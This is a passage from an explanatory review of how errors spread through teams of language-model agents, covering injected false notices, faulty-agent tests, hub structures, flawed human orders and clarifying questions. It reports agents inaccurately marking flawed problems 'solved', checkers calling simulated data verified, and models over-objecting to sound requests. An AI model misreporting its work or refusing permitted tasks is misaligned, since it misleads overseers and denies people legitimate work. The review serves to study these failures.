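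Agents can sometimes use their existing knowledge to correct an error they share. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion among three agents, at least one of which had read a false passage, with a majority vote among three agents that had read the same material but never talked. When only one agent had read the passage, discussion was no better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. When two or all three had read it, discussion beat the vote by as much as 24 points, although one of the three models tested improved on only some of the tasks.

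A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points under voting, but generic warnings did little in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps a model is more likely to discount a background passage than a worked-out answer to the question it was given, but neither study tested this.

A supervisor who sees an agent reject a false statement also shouldn't assume that the replacement is true. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied agents that revised their answers after a debate or a review. Depending on the model and the test, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong. Accuracy can still rise when most changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower it. On competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 37% to 45% over five rounds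 of debate.

### A chain in which the error score fell

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured errors that the models made themselves. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored the claims from 0 (well supported) to 1 (poorly supported).

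In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The final score was 0.64 times the first, which is a gain of about 0.8 per handoff. But much of the fall may come from the choice of models. The averages by model and position show that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs, and that Llama 3 70B, which had the lowest error score, always went last in the three-agent chains.

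A separate test with the models in different orders suggests that the handoffs helped and that the choice of the last model also matters. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, but 0.33 to 0.34 when it went last and could read the other two models' answers. When Llama went last, the final score was 0.26 to 0.27.

A lower error score also didn't mean a more accurate answer. Factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

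| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Deleting or softening a claim lowers the error score without making the answer more informative. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to such deletions and to needless changes. But if agents had really corrected a third of the claims, accuracy should have risen, so the lower error score may partly reflect vaguer wording.

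### How far the results may hold for stronger models

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026. Singh and Pawar's chains ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Bu and colleagues used four small models with extended reasoning switched off. Gong and colleagues' newer receivers included GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus. The exact percentages probably don't apply to stronger models.

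Stronger senders make fewer mistakes, so they pass on fewer. In Gong and colleagues' tests, stronger senders reduced the number of right answers lost but didn't eliminate the losses. Stronger receivers weren't consistently safer. Kimi K2.6 solved more SQL questions alone than GPT-4o-mini did, but gave up a larger share of its right answers (32% compared with 21%). Hussain and Nielbo found that models with more knowledge gave up fewer right answers on multiple-choice tests, while model size made no difference.

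Greater ability should help most when an agent can work out the answer or test it. In *XYEval* (2026), which tested newer models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, agents often recovered from a user's misleading suggestion by running software tests. Ability helps less with a fact the agent can only look up, such as the currency in a contract.

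## Does it matter where in the structure the error enters?

When the planner is the hub in the billing job, its currency error reaches all four coding agents. If only the agent designing the invoice gets the currency wrong, the other three still use Canadian dollars, and the planner may detect the mismatch when it collects the results. Experiments suggest that an error at the hub spreads much further than one elsewhere, although a hub doesn't necessarily make more errors than other agents.

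### One false notice in six frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* tracked a single false notice through six software frameworks for building agent teams. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. Each team had three or four agents, usually including a reviewer. The researchers added the notice, a plausible but out-of-date claim that a data source had moved, to the standing instructions of the agent that first received the team's work.

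An agent counted as having adopted the notice's false claim if its output stated or relied on the claim, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had. The claim moved along the chains one agent at a time, but it reached most of the LangGraph team by the second message and both meshes within about three messages.

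The reviewers didn't stop the claim, but they probably had nothing to check it against, like the reviewer in the financial chain. The notice was also in an agent's own instructions, which agents are built to follow. The experiment therefore shows how fast an unchallenged claim spreads, but it is weaker evidence of how well agents resist a claim they could check.

### When a small error grows

The paper models the spread much as epidemiologists model a disease. Each agent i has a probability sᵢ of holding the false claim. Two numbers control how this changes from one round of messages to the next:

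- **β, the adoption probability:** the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given listener in one round.
- **δ, the recovery rate:** the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether by correcting it or forgetting it.

The rule for each agent is:

new sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold it and picked it up from at least one of the agents j that it hears from. The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all those agents are multiplied together. When the probabilities are small, the rule is approximately:

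new sᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ + β × (sum of sⱼ)

Take a star with a hub and four workers, where β and δ are both 0.1. The hub starts with a 2% chance of holding the claim and each worker with a 1% chance. The hub hears from all four workers, and each worker hears only from the hub. After one round:

hub: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × (4 × 1%) = 2.2%

each worker: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%

Every probability has grown by 10%, and will grow by about 10% again in the next round. With a recovery rate of 0.3, the same calculation gives 1.8% and 0.9%, so the error shrinks by 10% per round.

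The sums in brackets show what the structure contributes. Replacing each agent's number with the total of the numbers it hears turns the hub's 2 into 4 and each worker's 1 into 2. Everything doubles, and this factor of 2 is called ρ(A), the spectral radius of A, where A is the table of who hears whom. Each round multiplies a small error by 1 − δ + βρ(A), so the error grows when:

βρ(A) > δ

In a star where messages travel both ways, ρ(A) is the square root of the number of workers, so it is 3 with nine workers. In a mesh of five agents, each agent receives messages from the other four, and ρ(A) is 4.

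To test the model, the researchers ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per structure, and counted how many agents repeated a random codeword. They then chose the β and δ that best matched the spread. The table also lists ρ(A) and the product βρ(A).

| Structure | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
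| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The star and the mesh are far above the threshold. But the chain doesn't meet the growth condition, and the codeword still reached 92% of its agents. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is always zero because no message ever returns to an agent that has already spoken. The condition tests whether an error can keep building up by going around a loop. An error can pass once through every agent without a loop, so a team that fails the condition isn't necessarily safe. (Whether the condition amounts to string stability is a separate question.)

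The low recovery rates also need careful interpretation, because a random codeword is neither true nor false and the agents had no reason to correct it. The fit shows that the equations can reproduce how fast text spreads, but it doesn't measure how often agents correct a mistake.

The condition also does not prove that extra connections are dangerous. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) shows that denser connections do not affect the threshold if each sender has a fixed communication budget. If each agent in a five-agent mesh divides one unit of influence among four listeners, β is a quarter of its value with a single listener and ρ(A) is four times as large, so βρ(A) is the same. In the table, the mesh has by far the lowest β, and its βρ(A) is only slightly above the star's.

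### A mistake at the hub and a mistake by a worker

*From Spark to Fire* also compared two starting points in the star-shaped teams. When the hub received the false notice, every agent adopted it in both frameworks. When a worker received it, an average of 9.7% of agents adopted it in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

If these figures count all four agents, they are surprisingly low. One agent is 25% of the team, so lower figures would mean that even the worker that received the notice often didn't use it. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the hub selects it, so some of these workers may never have had a turn.

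The model predicts a much smaller gap. In a star with three workers, it predicts that an error starting at the hub has an early advantage of √3, or about 1.7, over one starting at a worker. The measured ratios were 10.3 in LangGraph and 6.3 in CrewAI. The difference is probably because the model uses the same β for every connection, although a worker reads the hub's text as an instruction and the hub reads a worker's text as a report it can ignore.

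Workers usually follow the hub. In *OptAgent* (2026), a system for managing buildings, specialist agents followed the central agent's plan in 82.7% of test cases. Departing from the plan generally lowered accuracy, so following it was usually sensible. But a worker that usually does better by following the hub will probably also follow it when the hub is wrong. Specialists running on larger models than the central agent's followed its plan somewhat less often.

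A mistake can also reach all the agents directly, without passing through a hub. *From Local Errors to System Failures* placed the same kind of factual error either in the agents' shared task or in a single agent's input. It tested six team structures with three models on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The shared error lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4.

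The structure still made a difference when the error was shared. With Qwen2.5-14B, a mesh fell from 38% accuracy to 8%, while a team that revised its work through feedback fell from 34% to 28%. The largest model was the most accurate without the error, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was present.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

Other research seems to show that a central agent makes a team safer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while a central agent limits the amplification to 4.4-fold. The first figure can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agents failed 53.4% of their tasks on average, and 17 times that would be more than 900%.

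The figures come from 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a structure and one of six benchmarks. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft and software repair. The researchers gave the single agents and the teams matched computing budgets. In the independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.

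Kim and colleagues define two kinds of amplification. The 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" figures, which estimate from the text of each run how much extra work coordination failures cause. The "task-level" figure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give slightly lower ratios:

| Arrangement | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
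|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central agent | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Mesh | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central agent plus messages between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent. The other teams failed about as often as a single agent, whatever their trace-level amplification. The mesh had higher trace-level amplification than the team with a central agent but succeeded slightly more often. In the paper's statistical analysis, trace-level amplification didn't significantly predict performance on its own.

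It is also unclear what the 17.2 figure measures, because independent agents exchange no messages and the same paper reports no coordination failures for them in a separate count.

The task-level averages also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, a central agent raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, cutting the failure rate to 0.57 times the single agent's. On Minecraft planning, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%, raising the failure rate to 1.66 times the single agent's. The finance questions had parts that several agents could research at once. The planning tasks needed a few steps in order, and the team wasted effort by dividing them up. These failures don't show that an error grew as it passed between agents, because a team can also fail by running out of budget.

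### What a central agent can catch

A central agent can still remove some of its workers' errors. Kim and colleagues found that teams with a central agent left out earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Errors that built up through rounding or unit conversion fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%, perhaps because a slightly wrong number looks much like a right one.

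Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested this protection by making one agent in a team unreliable. They either rewrote the agent's role to make it introduce subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages. The teams used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for programming, math, translation and judging text. Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in teams where all agents exchanged messages and 23.7% in chains.

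This result doesn't conflict with the finding that a false notice at the hub reached every agent, because Huang and colleagues never made the top agent unreliable. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, and a sound judge chose between their answers. In the other, the faulty agent was a problem solver whose work a sound critic reviewed. The experiment shows that hierarchy protects a team from a faulty worker, but it didn't test what happens when the agent judging the work is faulty.

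Both findings follow from the hub's position. A worker's error has to pass through the hub to reach the other workers, so the hub can stop it, but the hub's own error goes straight to all of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the same error may stay local when a central agent compares workers against independent evidence, or spread everywhere when that agent broadcasts one false premise. The hub can also erase a worker's correct finding by summarizing the results inaccurately.

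The protection depends on the hub having something to compare. Huang and colleagues' judge had two answers to the same question. In the billing job, though, the coding agents do different parts of the work. The planner can compare the currency on the invoice with the currency in the charging code, but it may have nothing to compare with the invoice's layout.

The most capable model doesn't necessarily belong at the hub, even though mistakes there can spread further than a worker's. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in the same team for a web research test. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weaker central agent did better than the reverse. The workers did most of the searching, so their ability may have mattered more.

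### Failures that begin with the planner

In a chain, the first agent has a reach similar to a hub's because everything after it builds on its output. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied chains of three agents called a planner, an executor and a critic, and concluded that most failures the chain couldn't repair began with the planner. These are the planners' error rates on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using models that were no longer current by late 2026:

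| Planner | Exam questions | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |

The name "planner" is misleading, because this agent proposed an answer to the question and didn't divide up any work. The executor then saw the question and the proposed answer, and the critic saw the question and both answers. Later agents rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, at rates between 0.25% and 1.9%, so few failures could begin with them.

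The rule for assigning blame also counts a failure against the planner whenever all three agents answer wrongly, even if the other two would have failed without its help. Many failures probably happened just because the questions were hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15.2% of the logic questions wrong as a planner and 15.6% wrong when it worked alone.

Later agents could repair a poor first answer when they were more capable than the agent that gave it. GPT-4o planners got 11.0% of the programming questions wrong. When GPT-4o was also the executor and critic, the final answers were wrong just as often. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the critic, only 0.8% of the final answers were wrong. Both later agents could see the original question, which also made correction much easier in the chains of math agents described earlier.

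*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes a smaller share of failures to planners and central agents, 18% to 29% in its collection of failed runs. An even split across a team of four or five would give each agent 20% to 25%. A central agent may therefore be no more likely than other agents to cause a failure, even though its mistakes spread further.

### Errors that enter early and stay hidden

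When an error enters also matters. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six agent systems and had Claude read each run in full to trace the failure to its origin. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through, and its effect became visible after another 67% of the run. Thirteen faults arose during task setup, ten of them in how the work was delegated or handed over, and 58 arose during planning or execution.

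This doesn't prove that early errors are more dangerous than late ones. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, which pushes the estimate toward the start. They also studied only failed runs, so they couldn't count early errors that agents corrected in successful ones.

Agents in the study often had a chance to recover. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but none of the responses removed the error.

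How easily agents can recognize an error may matter as much as where it enters. *OrchestraBench* (2026) introduced five kinds of failure into a chain of arithmetic steps run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs for each kind. When a tool stopped working, the agent did the calculation by hand and always recovered. When the instructions were ambiguous, it recovered in 30% of runs. It never recovered from misleading context, conflicting results from other agents or an action taken too soon, and these errors reached every later step. Rewording the task to give it a business setting lowered recovery to 70% for the broken tool and raised it to 40% for the ambiguous instructions.

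### Correcting an error late

Even when someone notices an error, there is more to repair the longer it has been in the team's work. *From Spark to Fire* tested correcting a false claim at three different times and counted the rounds of work it had affected by then. The average was 1.0 for corrections at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

The paper calls this "consensus inertia", meaning that a team becomes harder to correct as its work builds up. The numbers support a narrower conclusion, because a later correction almost inevitably follows more rounds of faulty work. The count measures how much there is to repair, not how strongly the agents resist correction. The researchers also sent the correction to a different agent at step 4 than at the other two steps, which makes the timings harder to compare.

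Restoring a saved copy of the work can remove faulty files, but it doesn't correct the instruction that produced them. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. In the billing job, a manager could restore every file and restart the coding agents, but they would again write code that charges customers in US dollars unless someone also changed the task descriptions.

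## What happens when the mistake is in the person's own instruction?

An agent that rereads the original task can catch another agent's mistake but not the leader's, because the leader's order also defines what counts as success. In the billing job, a checker that compares the invoices with the manager's order finds US dollars in both and approves them.

An order can also be wrong when every statement in it is true. *XYBench* (2026) points out that many misconceptions are about how to reach a goal, and that a fact-check can't detect them. In the earlier example, the invoices really are late, but a clerk's approvals cause the delay. An agent that checks every statement in the order for new software finds nothing to correct.

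Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes coding agents that submit changes that pass their own checks but don't do what the user intended. The agent bases the code and the tests on the same understanding of the task, so both repeat any mistake in the instruction.

It is hard to measure how often people give bad instructions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and attributed about 15% of the misalignments between agent and developer to ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent instructions. Excluding cases whose cause was unclear from the log raises the share to 21%. Both figures probably miss many instructions that were clear but wrong, because the log looks normal when an agent does exactly what it was told. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that agents' own unchecked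 assumptions triggered 30.7% of the decisive errors in 1,184 failed runs.

### Bug reports with a wrong diagnosis

Users who report a software bug often guess at its cause. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes a bug in f1_score, a function that measures how accurately a program assigns labels. The function was supposed to average over only the labels the user had selected. The user blamed the bug on selections that included label 0, but the function ignored every selection. A coding agent opened the relevant code, accepted the user's explanation and added a special rule for label 0, which didn't fix the bug.

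To test this more widely, Zhang and colleagues took bug reports that at least three of five models had already solved. They had a model write a plausible but wrong explanation of each bug and added it to the report. They let an agent work on the bug until it had gathered the relevant code, then froze the record and asked each model for the next step.

On the benchmark's flawed-instruction cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong 20% of the time, GPT-4o 35% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 49%. These models are now old, and the percentages are rough because another model did the scoring, and it agreed with human judges only about 76% of the time on a sample from the whole benchmark. The scoring model also gave the lowest score to replies with no usable action, so not every failure shows that the explanation misled the model being tested.

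An agent can at least test a wrong diagnosis by running the code, which is rarely possible with a wrong goal.

### Noticing a flaw and still reporting success

Newer models are much better at noticing impossible instructions, but they don't always report them clearly. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other contained a value or assumption that made it impossible. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", but the prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

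In one family of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. In one example, the loads lift the beam's left end by about 3.5 millimeters, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading there of 2.84 millimeters downward.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three other recent Claude models rejected between 23 and 28 each, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Claude Haiku 4.5 two. The three recent models missed 12 in all. In 11 of these cases, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and marked the original "solved".

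An engineer who read the whole reply could see what had happened, but an agent that read only the status would treat the original problem as solved. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured answer. A chain of agents could therefore correct the leader's mistake without the leader learning of it. That may be harmless if the gauge reading was a typing error, but not if the gauge is broken and the engineer keeps using it.

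The exact scores aren't very stable. Eight of the 12 misses came from the beam-and-gauge family, and Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three runs but only 12 in a later one. The flaws were also contradictions within the problem, so a capable model can find them by doing the calculation. The order for US dollars, however, contradicts only the contracts, which an agent may never open.

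### Filling gaps by guessing

Agents often fill in what an instruction leaves out. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to show "churned users", meaning customers who have left. The instruction didn't define the term, so the agent counted everyone who had not logged in for 30 days, without asking for the organization's own definition.

Some ways of giving instructions make such failures more likely. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched for habits in simulated users that made agents fail, while keeping the tasks solvable. The habits included giving very little information and adding requests one at a time. Success rates fell in all 28 combinations of agent and task type, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. When users gave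 little information or left assumptions uncorrected, agents often trusted the users' reports without checking them.

This stress test searched for habits that lowered the scores, so the drop doesn't show how much ordinary users lower success. The effect also depended on which model played the user. On telecom support tasks, GPT-5.4's success fell by 25 points with the original simulated user but by only 4 to 5 points when other models played the same role.

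### When a manager agent sets the wrong task

None of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined had a human leader, but in some of them a manager agent gave the wrong order. In a system called CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of specialist agents and describes the task to them. In 20% of the system's 59 failed runs, the failure began when the manager garbled the task or gave the group a different one.

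Checking the specialists' work didn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues recorded incorrect verification in 44 of the 95 runs. Six of these began with a corrupted handoff and two with a defective task description, so a checker could approve a sound solution to the wrong problem. Most of the others began with a bad decision or an invented fact.

Errors passed through a median of five hops, with a range of two to eight, before anything visibly failed. A hop is any reuse of the wrong information, by the same agent or another. Typically, an agent reached a wrong conclusion, sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it.

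Agents had received most of the evidence they failed to use. In 41 of the 68 runs with evidence against the error, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One checker, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Similarly, models marked mechanics problems "solved" after pointing out the flaw.

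Wang and colleagues estimate that a task contract, which fixes the goal and the criteria for success at the start, could have addressed 67% of the failures. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have addressed 74%. Both estimates come from the model that annotated the runs, and nobody reran the agents with these controls. A contract should help when a manager agent garbles a person's order, but it would preserve a mistake in the order itself.

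### Losing a goal when the work is divided

A team can also neglect a goal that its leader stated clearly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents. The job was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager gave each coder one part of the job, and the coders couldn't message each other.

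The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis.

No program could meet both goals. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within $1,000 means treating at most 14 patients, so the program would miss at least half of the cases. In a real project, an order with two incompatible goals would be a leader error. The conflict doesn't explain the team's lower safety score, though, because the single agent received the same two goals.

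With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team, and a small gap on one task is weak evidence of a small gap on another.

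### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had a model read the record of every run and note whether any agent tested the complete program, found that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than the single agent. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the job even when it saw a harmful result.

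Following an assignment this closely is often sensible, because a coder that rewrites other agents' work can cause new problems. But nobody had made any coder responsible for the safety of the whole program.

The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of the gain remained after adjusting statistically for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. If the gain is much smaller after the adjustment, that suggests these three behaviors explain much of it.

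| Arrangement | Gain (percentage points) | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviors account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. This is a correlation, and the annotating model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its annotations. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap.

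Srinivasan and colleagues tested several obvious remedies that did not reliably close the gap. They had agents review each other's work, sometimes with a focus on safety. They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. In another version, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models on the sepsis task.

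The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document. The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the finished program's safety and could change any file. The safety document set out the requirements for the whole program, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. The lead made the team more likely to find and fix problems. The document had little effect on either, but it seems to have made the coders' decisions more cautious. On the sepsis task, the combination brought teams up to the single agent's level. On the news task, teams came close to that level, except those using Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

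These remedies restore a goal the leader has already stated. If the leader leaves out safety, the manager agent may leave it out of the document too, and if the leader sets the wrong target, the safety lead may enforce that target. The leader's mistakes have to be caught earlier, when the leader gives the order.

### Clarifying questions

An agent can ask about an unclear order before starting work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured the benefit of asking with 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before writing any code. The table shows the share of projects that passed every test.

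| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss caused by the incomplete requests. It probably worked better than it would in an ordinary office, because the agents had instructions to clarify critical details, the client knew the complete requirements, and a second agent checked the client's answers. But a manager who mistakenly believes that the contracts are in US dollars would give the wrong answer.

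In an example from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an agent asked which year a request referred to, and the four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed. The agent would have done better to look at the website first and ask whether 2024 was acceptable.

Agents don't often ask clarifying questions on their own initiative. When simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* asked for information, GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 12%. No other model exceeded 5%. The questions were often poor, too. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant.

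The benefit of asking also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that getting the requested information would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but only about 3 points when a constraint is unclear. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as agents asked more questions, performance often leveled off or fell while the burden on the user grew.

The fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of that burden. If an agent works acceptably for 40 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 40/5 + 1 = 9 agents. If answering each agent's questions before it starts takes another 3 minutes, the fan-out falls to 40/8 + 1 = 6. The questions can still be worth the time. At GPT-5.6 Luna's success rates, nine agents that asked nothing would complete about 0.5 projects, and six that asked questions would complete about three. But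 those rates come from requests that lacked essential information, and questions would help much less if the instruction were nearly complete.

Designers can partly control how often agents interrupt the user. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing information was critical and the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer. It asked 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the prompt described a busy executive. When the prompt described the busy executive, agents succeeded less often overall, but each question helped more. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes that agents hold non-urgent questions until the user returns, which would avoid some interruptions without losing the answers.

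### Repeating the order back

An agent can also restate the order before acting on it. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, treats reading back dates, codes and dollar amounts as standard practice, because speech recognition may have transcribed them wrongly. In text, a restatement can expose a planner's misunderstanding or a manager's typing error, but a manager who believes the mistaken order is right will probably confirm the restatement.

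If an agent restates an order along with its consequences, the manager might notice even a sincere mistake. For example, when told to bill in US dollars, the agent could reply "Customers who now owe 100 Canadian dollars will owe 100 US dollars" instead of just "I will bill in US dollars." The agent would have to read the contracts first to know this.

Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence that restatements would help. After the conversation with the client, a separate copy of the agent answered questions about what the client wanted. The code met a requirement in 86% to 91% of cases when the answer about it was right, and in 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong, depending on the model. A manager who read such answers before the coding began could see which requirements were most at risk. But the client in the experiment never saw them, so it is unknown how many mistakes a real client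 would have corrected.

An agent can also understand an instruction correctly and still fail to follow it. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but the code failed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a travel-planning agent that said it was clicking on July 4 when the screen showed July 9 selected.

Reading one restatement takes less of the manager's time than answering questions from every agent, but it checks only the handoff from the manager to the planner. The planner could restate the billing order correctly and still drop "Canadian" from the coding agents' instructions.

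### Permission to object

Agents may reject more bad orders if they have an explicit way to reject them. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models after replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows the results before and after the change, out of 30 pairs of problems (16 for Sonnet 5). A model got both right if it solved the valid problem and rejected the flawed one.

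| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

With the new format, the models rejected nearly every flawed problem, but three of the four solved fewer valid ones. Sonnet 5.5, which had already rejected most flawed problems, gained nothing overall. The new format changed the wording and also asked for an explanation, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

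Giving a model permission to object works badly when it can't tell a good request from a bad one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) invited a small model to point out false assumptions in questions. The model challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions, up from none, but also 57% of the questions with nothing wrong. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reminded image-editing models that they could refuse impossible requests. The four models whose refusals rose most also refused 18% to 36% of the possible requests.

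When most orders are sound, even a low rate of false objections can take up a lot of the leader's time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 orders are flawed. At the small model's rates, an agent would object correctly to 37 of them and wrongly to about 542 sound ones, so about 94% of its objections would be unfounded. Opus 4.8 rejected every flawed problem in the new format and wrongly rejected two of the 30 valid ones. At those rates, it would raise 50 correct objections and about 63 unfounded ones. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 wrongly rejected none, but with only 30 valid problems each, their true rate could still be several percent.

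## Can string stability be defined for a chain of language-model agents?

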